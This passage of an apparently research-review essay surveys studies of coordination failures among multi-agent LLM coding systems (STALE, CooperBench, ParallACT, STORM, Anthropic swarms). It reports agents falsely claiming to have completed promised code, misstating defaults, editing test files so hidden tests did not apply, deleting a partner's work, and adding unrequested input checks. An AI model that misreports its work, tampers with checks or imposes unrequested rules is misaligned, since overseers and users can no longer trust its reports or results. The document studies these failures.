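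With both parts in place, the systems solved between 40.0 and 88.9 per cent of the problems they had previously failed. In one case, the coder's only instruction in MetaGPT's plan was to handle an empty piece of text. After the monitor added examples and the steps to follow, the coder solved the problem.

The monitor's instructions refer to the original requirement as well as the plan, so it can restore details that the planner dropped. But this probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. In the one configuration the researchers broke down by cause, the repair fixed 83.9 per cent of the planner-coder failures, but also 57.1 per cent of the failures where the plan was wrong. More reasoning and more varied attempts evidently help with other errors too. The models were weak by current standards, and systems with GPT-3.5 or DeepSeek-Coder-V2 generally gained more than those with GPT-4o,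 so the gap may be smaller today.

Code helped expose these losses because each problem came with tests that someone else had written from the full requirement. A team that writes its own tests from the plan lacks this protection, because the tester may misread "remove duplicates" in the same way as the coder.

### A longer chain

Shafin, Rafi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Software Process Models for Multi-Agent Class-Level Code Generation*, added more hand-offs. Their agents followed the Waterfall process, in which each stage of development finishes before the next begins. A requirements engineer turned the task into a requirements document, an architect turned that document into a design, and a developer wrote the code from the design without receiving the original task. A tester wrote tests from the original task, and the developer had up to three rounds to fix any failures.

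Three models each wrote 100 Python classes, which are groups of functions that share data, under five workflows: a direct prompt, the full Waterfall, and three versions of the Waterfall that each left out one stage (requirements, design or testing). The researchers ran all 1,500 programs and inspected the failures by hand. The table compares the direct prompt with the full Waterfall. One class could have several causes of failure.

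| Classes out of 100 | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed all tests | 35 → 21 | 46 → 32 | 21 → 22 |
| Code missing | 4 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 50 → 2 |
| Wrong logic | 35 → 51 | 29 → 52 | 18 → 43 |
| Wrong form of result | 23 → 26 | 21 → 23 | 13 → 22 |
| Wrong or needless input checks | 2 → 14 | 3 → 9 | 1 → 10 |
| Flaw in the task or its tests | 47 → 59 | 52 → 49 | 24 → 49 |

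Averaged over the four Waterfall variants, the pass rate fell by 37.8 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 39.8 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, and rose by 9.5 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Claude's rate rose because it had left out the required class 49 times with a direct prompt, and the staged process almost eliminated that mistake. Its logic errors more than doubled, but that might have happened anyway once there was more code that could contain them.

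The increase in input checks looks most like drift. With a direct prompt, none of the models added a check stricter than the task required. Under the full Waterfall, such checks caused failures in 9 classes for GPT-4o mini and 6 for each of the others. Somewhere along the chain, a reasonable precaution became a requirement that the customer never set, which shows that a chain can add false information as well as lose what was true.

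Removing a hand-off made little difference to the number of whole classes passed, though it should have helped if hand-offs were the main problem. The three models passed 21, 32 and 22 of 100 classes with the full process, 23, 29 and 24 without the requirements stage, and 21, 31 and 29 without the design stage. Each model attempted each class only once, so differences of a few points could easily be chance.

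Removing the tester had a larger effect on two of the models. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 32 to 19 and Claude from 22 to 17, while GPT-4o mini hardly changed. The tester worked from the original task, so the developer could recover lost requirements from its reports. That may explain the drop, although tests also catch ordinary mistakes.

The last row of the table should be read with caution, because flaws in the tasks or their tests were among the most common causes of failure, and some tests contradicted the written description. When a task is ambiguous, it is hard to tell whether the chain lost the customer's meaning or the customer never expressed it.

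### A price that stays old

In the second form of drift, nobody drops or garbles anything. Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, study it with a benchmark called STALE, and explain it with the example of a price cache, a store of recently used prices that saves looking them up again. In the online shop, it would work as follows. The original code reads prices from a database, `db`, and writes them back:

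```python
def get_price(item):
    return db[item]

def update_price(item, price):
    db[item] = price
```

Agent A has the task of making price lookups faster. It adds a cache and changes both functions:

```python
saved = {}

def get_price(item):
    if item not in saved:
        saved[item] = db[item]
    return saved[item]

def update_price(item, price):
    db[item] = price
    saved.pop(item, None)
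```

The first line creates an empty cache. When someone asks for a price, `get_price` checks the cache, copies the price from the database if it isn't there, and returns the saved copy. The last line of `update_price` deletes the saved copy so the next lookup fetches the new price.

Meanwhile agent B, working from the original code, adds a function for changing many prices at once:

```python
def update_many(new_prices):
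    db.update(new_prices)
```

Each patch works alone, and Git can merge them without a conflict. Now suppose the mug costs €12 and the owner starts a sale:

1. A customer looks at the mug. `get_price("mug")` finds nothing in the cache, fetches 12 from the database, saves it and returns it.
2. The owner runs `update_many({"mug": 10})`. The database now contains 10, but the cache still contains 12.
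3. Another customer looks at the mug. `get_price("mug")` finds the saved 12 and returns it.

The second customer pays €2 too much because the cache still holds the old price. This inconsistent data disappears when someone restarts the shop's software. The drift is in agent B's assumption that writing to the database is enough to change a price, which was true when B read the code but became false when A added the cache. A restart doesn't correct that assumption, so the same fault will return at the next sale.

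How soon such a fault surfaces depends on what changed.

| One agent's change | What the other agent's code still does | First check that can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Renames a function | Calls the old name | Name resolution |
| Adds a required argument | Leaves it out | Type checking |
| Returns an object instead of text | Treats the result as text | Type checking, if the types are declared |
| Adds a cache | Writes only to the database | An integration test that reads a price, changes it in bulk and reads it again |

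A team that merges often could find the first kind within seconds. Finding the last kind requires a test that combines both agents' work, and neither agent had a reason to write one.

### Counting only what the merge broke

To measure drift of this kind, Xia and colleagues had to separate faults caused by combining two patches from faults that were already in one of them. They run the same set of tests three times: on patch A alone, on patch B alone, and on the merged code. Their interference count is the number of tests that fail on the merged code but pass with each patch alone:

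Δ = |F(merged) \ (F(A) ∪ F(B))|

Here F is the set of failing tests, and the backslash means "leaving out". Suppose test 3 fails with A alone, test 7 fails with B alone, and tests 3, 7, 8 and 9 fail after the merge. Then Δ is 2, because only tests 8 and 9 are new failures. Δ counts failing tests rather than the faults behind them, so one renamed function can add five to the count or nothing, depending on how many tests use it. The researchers also merge the same patches they tested alone, so a difference between two runs of the same model can't produce a false result.

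An early version of their grading produced false results. It ran each patch alone on only its own task's tests, but ran the merged code on both tasks' tests. If agent B's patch alone broke one of agent A's tests, the failure would appear only after the merge and look like interference. Agents had also edited test files, which sometimes prevented the hidden tests from being applied properly. Once the researchers discarded those edits and ran all the tests every time, nearly all the interference in patches based on real projects disappeared.

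A failed integration test alone is not enough to establish a coordination problem. Without the two runs on separate patches, an evaluator would blame an agent's ordinary bug on the design of the team.

### From 97 per cent to almost nothing

STALE has three sets of tasks, all based largely on Django, a Python framework for building websites. In the simplest set, the researchers add four small helper functions to Django, and an agent writes code that calls all four. While the agent works, a script standing in for a second agent changes the interfaces of some of these functions by renaming them, adding a required argument or changing what they return.

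For renames and added arguments, the number of failures always equaled the number of changed interfaces. That was almost guaranteed, since code that calls a function by a name that no longer exists can't work, so the effect of telling the agent about the change is more informative. When the agent received a message of about 130 tokens (roughly 100 words) describing the change, the mean number of failures across all three kinds of change fell from 2.50 to 0.04. The tests covered one, two, three and four changed interfaces equally often, an average of 2.5, so the message removed nearly every possible failure.

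The second set uses 12 helper functions that already exist in Django. Applying three kinds of change to each helper gives 36 tasks, and GPT-5.5 attempted every task three times. One helper, `phone2numeric`, converts the letters in a phone number to digits. The script renamed it while the agent was writing a new function that strips out spaces and hyphens and then calls the helper. The agent's function worked on its own and merged cleanly, but then stopped with an error because the old name was gone, although Python's error message listed the new name as a suggestion.

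Failures of this kind occurred in 105 of 108 runs. When the agent received a message about the change, 89 of 108 runs succeeded. Most of the 19 failures involved added arguments, where the agent sometimes edited the helper itself and its change conflicted with the script's edit. Of the runs that merged cleanly, 93 per cent succeeded, which implies that Git reported conflicts in about 12 of the 19 failures. Reported conflicts are less harmful than silent failures, because somebody has to resolve them before the code can run.

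Real messages are seldom as good as the ones in this test. The researchers generated them from the script, so they were complete and accurate, and they described a finished change. An agent that is still working might not yet know what it will rename. Real agents may also not ask for information. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, agents could consult a collaborator who knew the whole solution, but they spent under 5 per cent of their turns asking for help, and having the collaborator raised success by at most 5.5 percentage points. Those experiments used older models and harder tasks, but telling agents about changes may work better than waiting for them to ask.

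For the third set, Xia and colleagues looked for the problem in Django's real history. They collected pull requests (proposed changes that other developers review before merging) and paired those that had edited the same file. They kept the 417 pairs in which both tasks could start from the same commit and the human solutions merged cleanly. Agents did the two tasks in each pair separately. Interference appeared in 1 of 834 runs, where it broke one test.

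Two things help explain the contrast with 105 out of 108. Developers have usually adapted a pull request to the changes around it by the time it enters a project's history, so unresolved conflicts are hard to find there. One of the real changes behind the `phone2numeric` task, for example, altered a function's arguments but let old calls keep working. The selection also removed many candidates likely to cause trouble. In one batch, about 36 per cent of the pairs dropped out because their changes collided as text, and a third because the shared starting point was unsuitable, sometimes because it already contained part of a solution.

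A manager can't use either figure to estimate how often drift will break a team's code. The 97 per cent applies when one agent changes a function in an incompatible way and the other has to use it, while the rate of 1 in 834 applies to tasks that people had already made compatible. Both sets of tasks also leave out the hardest kind of drift, in which a rule changes but the interface doesn't. The controlled tasks change only interfaces, and the price cache, where a rule did change, appears only as an illustration.

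### How often human merges break

Records of human programmers' work give a rough idea of how common such faults are outside a laboratory. In *Early Detection of Collaboration Conflicts and Risks*, Brun, Holmes and colleagues (2013) repeated past merges in three projects with usable tests: Git, the programming language Perl and the storage system Voldemort. Of 1,694 merges, 266 had textual conflicts and 1,428 were clean. Of the clean merges, 24 failed to build and 109 built but failed their tests, so 133, or 9.3 per cent, were broken.

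The paper also gives a figure of 33 per cent, which one sentence describes as the share of clean merges that broke. The paper's counts show that it is the share of conflicts that Git could not detect, 133 of the 399.

The average covers large differences between projects. About 5 per cent of clean merges broke in Git, 16 per cent in Voldemort and 34 per cent in Perl. Some of the failures may also predate the merges, because Brun and colleagues assume for simplicity that developers commit only code that passes its tests. If developers committed failing code, a test that already failed on one side would count against the merge, as in STALE's first grading.

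*A Characterization Study of Merge Conflicts in Java Projects*, by Shen, Gulzar and colleagues, used a stricter procedure and found far fewer cases. It examined 117,218 merges in 208 projects, counting a build conflict only if both sides had built separately and a test conflict only if both had passed their tests. It found 15,886 merges with textual conflicts, 79 with build conflicts and 33 with test conflicts. These counts don't give a rate, because an unknown number of merges didn't meet the conditions for being tested. But the build conflicts confirm that STALE's mechanism is real, because in a typical one, one branch renamed a function and the other added a call to the old name.

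The rate could be higher for agents than for people, because people talk to each other and remember who is working on what, and because a company can run dozens of agents at once. It could also be lower, because agents finish tasks faster and so have less time to drift. Counting textual conflicts between agents isn't enough to find out, since build and semantic conflicts may not appear until after the text has merged (*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, 2026).

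### When everyone sees the same text

One way to keep agents from working with outdated files is to let them all edit a single copy. Pugachev (2025) tried this in *CodeCRDT* with a conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT), a data structure that lets several people or programs edit at once and guarantees that they all end up with the same text. Shared online documents work in a similar way.

In CodeCRDT, one agent writes an outline of the program with gaps marked as tasks. Up to five others then fill the gaps in parallel. To claim a task, an agent writes its name beside it, waits 50 milliseconds for the copies to synchronise, and starts work if its name is still there. Edits typically reach the other agents within that time.

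Pugachev used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to run each of six small web-programming tasks, such as a timer and a registration form, 50 times in parallel and 50 times in sequence. In all 600 runs, the text converged and nobody had to resolve a merge conflict. But among the 60 runs he inspected, he found agents declaring the same thing twice or using incompatible types.

It isn't clear how often this happened. The paper's overall estimate is that 5 to 10 per cent of runs had such conflicts, but the same passage gives rates of 20 per cent for simple tasks and 80 per cent for complex ones, which can't average less than 20. The parallel runs had fewer type errors per thousand characters than the sequential ones in five of the six tasks. The inspection therefore shows that conflicts can survive in a shared text, but not that sharing the text made the code worse overall.

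Part of the explanation may be that agents who share a file don't share a context. A model generates a function from the text in its prompt when it started. If that takes 20 seconds, another agent's edit can reach the file after 50 milliseconds and still not affect the function. Some drift remains, but it now lasts for one step of work instead of a whole task.

STORM goes further by rejecting edits based on files that have since changed, so its results better show which problems remain. Liu and colleagues tested it on 16 real Python projects from Commit0, a benchmark that keeps each project's tests but leaves its functions empty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to fill them in. Agents in separate worktrees passed an average of 63.8 per cent of each project's tests. With STORM, the average rose to 70.9 per cent, and to 82.5 per cent when every agent also left a short comment above its code explaining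 what the code was for. Much of the gain therefore depended on knowing what the other agents intended, which isn't always clear from the latest version of a file.

Most of the remaining failures in STORM began with edits that had passed its check. In nearly all the failed runs, agents had worked outside their assigned areas or several had edited the same file. Each edit was based on current files, but the edits conflicted with one another. Cho and Lee (2026), who also built a shared workspace on a CRDT in *AgentRoom*, conclude that the benefit came from coordination, such as letting agents claim files and announce what they are doing, rather than from automatic merging. *Code as Agent Harness* lists incompatible plans, duplicated tasks and different readings of the user's goal among the conflicts that such tools can't detect.

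Suppose two agents are editing the shop's code in a shared file. One decides that a customer can use the promo code SPRING only once, and writes a checkout rule to enforce this. In the same second, the other decides that regular customers can use it every month, and starts writing a reminder email to tell them so. Neither is working from outdated information, because neither decision had been written down when the other was made.

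## Coordination failure between agents working in parallel

The two agents set different rules for how often a customer can use the SPRING code. A single agent doing both jobs would have had to decide this only once. As a working test, a failure by several agents is a coordination failure if one agent with all their combined information completes the same job.

### Testing the definition

Suppose the shop needs a function that calculates sales tax for 20 countries, and the agent responsible is too weak to write it. The checkout fails, but a single agent running the same model would fail at the same function, so the test correctly finds no coordination failure. The model has to be the same in both cases, because comparing a team of weak agents with one strong agent would make a lack of skill look like a coordination failure.

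Requirements that can't all be met are harder to classify. *Relic* (Du, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a pair of features for Pillow, a Python image library. One must preserve a file's read-only status when a program saves the image to a different file. The other must, by default, make sure the new file is writable before saving, so the same save operation can't do both.

A single agent fails here too, so by the test this isn't a coordination failure either. But the test only counts successes, not whether an agent could detect the conflict. A single agent has both descriptions in its context, so it could notice that they conflict and ask which requirement matters more. Two agents that each see only one description can't, and whichever patch takes effect will break the other requirement.

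Chance is another problem, because a model can succeed at a task in one run and fail in the next. If a single agent and a pair of agents each have a 50 per cent chance of success at every task, coordination makes no difference, but the single agent will still succeed where the pair fails in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 per cent of tasks. Success rates over many tasks are more reliable, and the difference between the single agent's rate and the pair's is the coordination gap. To attribute a particular failure to coordination, a researcher needs more evidence, such as each patch passing its tests alone while the merged code fails, as in STALE.

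### Two agents, two features

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. The researchers started from 34 real pull requests and wrote further features that developers might want at the same time, making 199 features in all. The features are grouped into pools, and any two from the same pool make a task, so a pool of six gives 15 tasks. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines in 1.4 files. For each pool, the researchers also wrote a joint solution that passes every feature's tests, to show that the features are compatible. The researchers' separate solutions to the two features conflict in 77.3 per cent of tasks.

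Two agents running the same model each receive one feature to implement and a separate copy of the repository. Neither can see the other's files, but they can send messages, which appear in the other agent's next prompt. When both have finished, software tries to combine their patches with an ordinary Git merge. If that doesn't produce working code, it tries keeping the conflicting lines from both patches, and then tries a small model that Khatua and colleagues trained to resolve trivial conflicts such as formatting. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent implements both features.

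| Model | Tasks completed by one agent | Tasks completed by two | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) | 27% |

Khatua and colleagues put the success rate of pairs at about 25 per cent for the two leading models, roughly half the single-agent rate. Coding skill did not prevent the drop, since MiniMax-M2 ranked in the middle on its own but lost the most in a pair. The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty, partly because a pair can't do much worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent nearly always fails.

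The agents' limited individual ability can't explain the whole gap. In an October 2026 revision of the paper, Khatua and colleagues report that the best models still failed about half the time on pairs of features that each agent could implement alone. Pairs of human developers given tasks under the same constraints completed nine out of ten, while agents completed three out of ten, so dividing the work does not in itself make these tasks hard.

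### Agreeing where to edit and agreeing what to build

The agents spent up to 20 per cent of their steps on messages. Khatua and colleagues ran the pairs again without messages to measure their effect. With GPT-5, messages raised the success rate from 13.9 to 20.4 per cent when Git alone did the merging. After the other two merging methods had run, the rate was 27.9 per cent with or without messages. The agents had used messages to avoid collisions that a simple tool could resolve afterwards. None of the five models did significantly better with messages than without.

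Khatua and colleagues explain this by separating two kinds of agreement. Spatial coordination, the only kind Git checks, means agreeing on where to edit so that two agents don't change the same lines. Semantic coordination means agreeing on what to build, including the values and behaviour that both agents' code relies on.

Their example comes from Jinja, a Python library that fills in templates for web pages. Its `groupby` function sorts items into groups, for instance users by city. One agent had to add an option that controls whether "CA" and "ca" count as different cities, and the other had to add an option that reverses the order of the groups. Leaving out some details, the first line of the function should have ended up like this:

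```python
def do_groupby(environment, value, attribute, default=None,
               case_sensitive=False, reverse=False):
```

The agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about file names and line numbers. To avoid a merge conflict, the second agent added both options to its own copy. It reported that `case_sensitive` was `True` by default, although the first agent had correctly said `False`. Neither agent noticed the difference, and the task failed. Both values are valid, so only a test that groups "CA" with "ca" can show which default the program uses.

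The experiment's instructions probably encouraged this behaviour. They required agents to prevent merge conflicts, share exact line ranges and divide each file into non-overlapping sections, but did not require them to agree on defaults or on how the features should behave together. Khatua and colleagues found that revising the instructions brought only marginal gains, but most of their revisions also concerned merge conflicts.

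Some communication habits were associated with fewer conflicts. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29.4 per cent of runs had a conflict, compared with 51.5 per cent of runs without a first-turn plan. Pairs that avoided conflicts also mentioned more line numbers and asked fewer questions relative to the plans they shared. These are correlations, and pairs may have asked more questions because they were already struggling.

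### Why the pairs failed

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs by hand and assigned each a cause. The most common cause, at 42 per cent, was expectation, meaning that one agent had clearly announced its work and the other carried on as if that work did not exist. In one run, an agent said it would call a function its partner was adding, and the partner said where the code would go. The first agent then wrote its part as though the partner's code would not be there, and the merge failed.

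Commitment failures accounted for 32 per cent. In these cases, agents did not do what they had promised, or claimed to have done something they had not. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported it as complete, but the merged code did not contain it. Its partner had built on the claim and could not verify it without access to the first agent's copy of the repository.

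The remaining 26 per cent were communication failures in a narrower sense. One agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and received no answer, so both continued with assumptions that might not match.

These percentages represent 21, 16 and 13 of the 50 runs, so the ranking of the three causes is less certain than their existence. Khatua and colleagues counted a failure as a coordination failure only if the conversation showed evidence of one, and otherwise attributed it to faulty code. This rule keeps ordinary bugs out of the count but tends to miss clashes that neither agent mentioned.

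Expectation and commitment failures both depend on the two copies being isolated from each other. Developers on separate branches can normally read each other's commits. An agent that could do the same would not have to rely on its partner's claim about the check at lines 100 to 104.

In a smaller experiment on 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30.0 per cent with four. These tasks were easier than most, since pairs succeeded on only about a quarter of the full set. If each extra agent brought an extra feature, success would have fallen even without new coordination problems. The two-agent rate corresponds to about 83 per cent per feature, which would give 57 per cent for three features and 47 per cent for four. The actual rates were well below that, so larger groups probably did coordinate worse. But there is no single-agent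 result for three or four features for comparison, and none of the rates corresponds to a whole number of successes out of 46.

### When two developers don't know about each other

The agents in CooperBench knew they had a partner, but in a large company, two developers may each give an agent a request without knowing about the other's. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation with a benchmark called ParallACT, which has 155 tasks in 11 projects. Each task combines a real request from an existing benchmark with a second request that the researchers or GPT-5.6 Sol wrote to go with it.

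In the 85 contradictory tasks, both requests change the same code. One task concerns `isidentifier`, a function in the automation tool Ansible that checks whether a piece of text is a valid variable name. One developer wants stricter rules that reject non-English letters and reserved words such as `None`. The other wants an option that accepts names with dots, such as `foo.bar`, if every part is valid. The name "contradictory" is misleading, because a programmer can satisfy both requests by adding the option and applying the stricter rules to each part.

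In the 70 complementary tasks, the changes made for the two requests have to use the same interface. For example, Vuls, a vulnerability scanner, identifies devices by standard names. One request is for Vuls to recognise a certain family of network switches and output a name for the hardware. The other is for it to choose software names based on the hardware it has recognised, so the full result requires both changes.

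Mediratta and colleagues ran several checks on every task before accepting it. A contradictory task had to meet five conditions:

1. The original code fails both developers' tests.
2. The reference solution to each request passes its own tests.
3. Applying the two solutions one after the other fails the combined tests.
4. Merging them with Git also fails.
5. A joint solution passes.

The fifth condition rules out impossible pairs like the one from Pillow. The third and fourth ensure that no simple merge of the reference solutions is enough. For a complementary task, the two reference solutions had to fail the integration test individually and pass it together.

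Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 50 contradictory and 35 complementary tasks. A single agent given both requests completed 62 per cent of the contradictory tasks and 86 per cent of the complementary ones. Two agents working in parallel, each unaware of the other, completed 16 and 57 per cent. Three open-weight models, each run in two harnesses, showed a similar pattern on all 155 tasks, with average completion falling from 60 to 19 per cent on contradictory tasks and from 72 to 53 per cent on complementary ones.

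The clearest evidence that coordination failure was the cause comes from runs in which the agents could see the tests. A single agent that could run both sets of tests completed 98 per cent of the contradictory tasks, while parallel agents that could each run only their own tests completed 38 per cent. Helping each agent get its own half right therefore left most of the gap between single and parallel agents.

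### What closed the gap

Mediratta and colleagues then gave the agents more information, a way to talk or a different schedule. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.8. Cost is the number of tokens used on contradictory tasks, weighted by price and scaled so that the single agent's cost is 1.

| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 1.00 |
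| Parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 1.17 |
| Parallel, aware of each other | 26% | 60% | 1.14 |
| Messages in a shared file | 20% | 63% | 1.42 |
| Agreed checkpoints in a shared file | 22% | 71% | 1.63 |
| Agreed checkpoints with separate inboxes | 32% | 77% | 2.23 |
| Messages, and each agent sees both requests | 56% | 83% | 2.74 |
| Taking turns, one turn each | 54% | 77% | 1.18 |
| Taking turns, two turns each | 50% | 80% | 1.88 |

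Knowing about the other agent made no statistically significant difference. On contradictory tasks, agents that used checkpoints with inboxes, and so had to announce and reconcile each change before continuing, scored significantly higher than agents with no contact, but still 30 points below the single agent. With only 50 and 35 tasks, differences of a few points between rows mean little.

Part of the trouble with messages was that agents had to check for them, and they did so mostly at the start and end of their work. About a third of messages went unread, and agents read only 21 to 23 per cent before their first edit. A harness that puts messages straight into the prompt, as CooperBench's does, would remove this delay, but CooperBench's results suggest the gap would remain.

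Showing the agents both requests helped much more. When they could see both, the agents chose one of them to own the disputed code in 85 per cent of the contradictory runs. Runs with an owner succeeded 61 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for runs without one. In 15 per cent of conversations, one agent did both jobs and the other withdrew, which solved the coordination problem by giving up the division of work.

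Taking turns closed most of the gap with almost no extra overhead, because the second agent started from the first one's finished code. But on contradictory tasks, the second agent removed at least half of the first one's lines in 23 per cent of hand-offs. Showing agents the history of earlier edits made this worse. They often mistook the other agent's work for a failed attempt at their own task and replaced it.

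Having a model reconcile the patches after both agents had finished helped little when the agents were unaware of each other. Success on contradictory tasks rose from 14 per cent with an ordinary Git merge to 16 per cent, and success on complementary tasks stayed at 54 per cent. Agents with checkpoints and inboxes gained more, rising from 22 to 32 per cent on contradictory tasks and from 69 to 77 per cent on complementary ones. These results are weak evidence about reconciliation in general, because the model was the small one from CooperBench, which was trained to resolve trivial conflicts. A stronger model that knew both requests might do much better. The second agent in a hand-off does something similar, since it fits its own request into the first agent's code.

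CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026), a report on experiments with GPT-5.5, also found that taking turns avoided coordination failures. In 7 of 28 tasks, a team working in parallel broke a feature that a single agent got working, but this never happened when the agents took turns. Chance can produce such cases, but it would have affected the agents taking turns as well.

Taking turns makes agents wait, which is impractical if hundreds of them share a codebase. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) proposes planning the work so that agents working at the same time have separate parts of the code, and a patch that changes an interface is merged before the patches that use it. This requires accurately predicting what each agent will edit. In CooperBench, a planner divided 14 closely connected tasks by region of code, and 12 of the merges conflicted because the planner could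 not determine which lines the agents would need until they had written their code.

### Which failures show at the merge

Mediratta and colleagues ran each agent's patch alone to separate competence failures, where a patch fails its own tests, from integration failures, where both patches pass alone but no combination of them works. Integration failures made up 58 per cent of the parallel failures on contradictory tasks. Git reported a conflict in 98 per cent of those integration failures, so a team that merges often would learn about nearly all of them without running a test.

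On complementary tasks, by contrast, the patches in 53 per cent of failures merged cleanly but used inconsistent names, function arguments or data formats. The failures that are easiest to detect thus come from agents editing the same code, and a team that keeps its agents in separate files is left mainly with these mismatches, which are harder to detect.

ParallACT can't show how often either kind occurs in practice, because its tasks were chosen to need coordination. It also has only two agents per task.

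### Eighty agents build a game

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tested much larger groups on a less clearly defined task. Swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the swarm shared a forum and a repository. Some swarms received only a general instruction to form teams, some received a list of roles, and some had one agent as chief executive.

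The researchers measured the proportion of pull requests that the swarm merged, and how much the agents shared code. An agent's code sharing in a file is the proportion of that file that other agents wrote. The researchers averaged this over files to get one figure per agent, giving more weight to files where the agent had written a larger proportion.

Suppose an agent wrote 90 per cent of one file and 10 per cent of another. Its code sharing is 0.1 in the first and 0.9 in the second, and the weighted average is (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18. An agent that wrote 5 per cent of each of ten files would score 0.95. A low score means the agent mostly kept to its own files.

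Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files but merged few of their changes, and the merged share fell steeply as the swarms grew. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, and both left most of them open. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, but largely because the typical agent hardly touched other agents' files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with relatively high code sharing, though its sharing was still low in absolute terms.

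Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly avoided the need to coordinate because they kept to separate files, so the merge rate alone would have made them look good at coordinating. This is a reasonable strategy if the job divides that way, but the parts of a game still have to follow the same rules, and neither measure covers that.

The games were poor under all three kinds of instruction. They ran at speeds unsuitable for people, their interfaces were hard to understand, and they were very difficult to learn. Anthropic attributes this to the models' poor taste in games. It is unknown whether coordination also played a part. By the definition above, a bad game is a coordination failure only if a single agent would have built a better one, and no single agent built a game for comparison.

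A problem peculiar to groups of identical models is that they tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time created a branch with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". This tendency causes collisions when agents need different names, but it could also help when they need to agree. Two copies of one model might both decide, without discussion, that `find_discount` should return whole percentages. A team that mixes models would lose that advantage.

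### What has changed with newer models

In May 2026, CooperBench (2026) reported that a single GPT-5.5 agent completed 56 per cent of the full set of tasks, while two agents working as equals completed 51 per cent. That was a drop of 5 points, compared with 20 for GPT-5. A lead agent that combined its own work with another agent's completed 61 to 62 per cent.

The improvement can't be attributed to the newer model alone, because these pairs could also exchange code through Git. Working in parallel also saved little time. The median task took a pair 3 minutes 26 seconds and a single agent 3 minutes 50 seconds, and the single agent ran on busier machines.

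Other results suggest that the narrower gap does not hold generally. Du and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 26 of 47 CooperBench tasks as a single agent and 13 as a pair. A pair completed 28 when the harness enforced working rules that the agents had adopted, such as reviewing changes before a merge.

Faults in the benchmark don't seem to explain the gap either. Du and colleagues judged 183 of the 652 tasks to be broken, including the impossible Pillow pair. In another, an option was named `compress` in the description but `compression` in the hidden tests. Without the broken tasks, GPT-5.5's success rates rose to 66.3 per cent for a single agent and 59.1 per cent for a pair, which widened the gap slightly. Du and colleagues stood to gain from removing these tasks, since their own system had passed only 21 of them, but the single-agent and pair results compared here came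 from other people's runs.

The content of agents' messages has improved since Khatua and colleagues found many that were vague, repetitive or wrong. In ParallACT, 88 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8's conversations about contradictory tasks dealt with the code that both agents needed to change, and 59 per cent reached a concrete agreement about names, arguments or who would edit what. Even so, success rates with messages stayed between 20 and 32 per cent. Some pairs agreed on a correct joint design but failed because one agent had changed variable names or the order of imports, or because each had left the merging to the other.

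GPT-5.5's failures on CooperBench were often just as basic. In 72 per cent of the failed pairs, no tests ran because the combined patch did not apply or the program could not load. Trying to run the merged code once would have exposed these faults. Access to each other's code also led the agents in 32 per cent of all pairs to copy from each other until both submitted the same patch, often with only one of the two features in it.

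## Invalid deliverables and false reports of completion

A patch that contains only one of two requested features can still merge, load and run. Unless somebody tests for the missing feature, the only information about it is the agents' report that the job is done. The patch is an invalid deliverable, and other agents may mistakenly build on it.

### Degrees of validity

Suppose the owner of the online shop wants to offer gift wrapping for €3. By now the agents have agreed that `find_discount` returns whole percentages, and one of them adds the new option to the checkout:

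```python
def total(basket, code, gift_wrap=False):
    return basket * (1 - find_discount(code) / 100)
```

The function accepts `gift_wrap` but ignores it. With SPRING, a €50 basket with gift wrapping should cost €43, but the function returns €40. Programmers call code like this a stub, because it has the right name and accepts the right inputs but doesn't do the work.

A deliverable can fall short at several points, and the table lists them from the most obvious to the least.

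| How far the deliverable gets | Example | What exposes the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing handed over | The agent reports a new checkout, but no file has changed | The list of changed files |
| Does not parse | A bracket is missing | The parser |
| Does not build or load | The checkout imports a function that no file defines | The build, or the first attempt to load the program |
| Runs, but part of it is a stub | `total` ignores `gift_wrap` | A test or a reader that looks for the €3 |
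| Passes only the agents' own tests | The agent adds the €3 before the discount, and its test expects the resulting €42.40 | A test by someone who knows the right price |
| Passes the hidden tests | Wrapping should be free for orders over €100, but no test covers this | The owner or a customer |
| Does what the user asked | The price is right in every case the owner cares about | |

A machine can expose the faults in the top three rows within seconds, without any information about the shop. For the stub and the rows below it, someone has to specify the correct result. A test that runs the stub can still pass if it checks only that `total(50, "SPRING", gift_wrap=True)` finishes without an error.

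This is the main limit on premise 2, that faults between agents tend to violate conditions a machine can check. Suppose a lead agent gives the new option to one worker and the €3 charge to another, and each assumes the other will connect the two, so neither does. Despite this coordination failure, the program parses, builds, merges and passes both workers' tests. Automated checks will catch the missing €3 only if someone has turned the owner's request into a test.

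### Eleven options that did nothing

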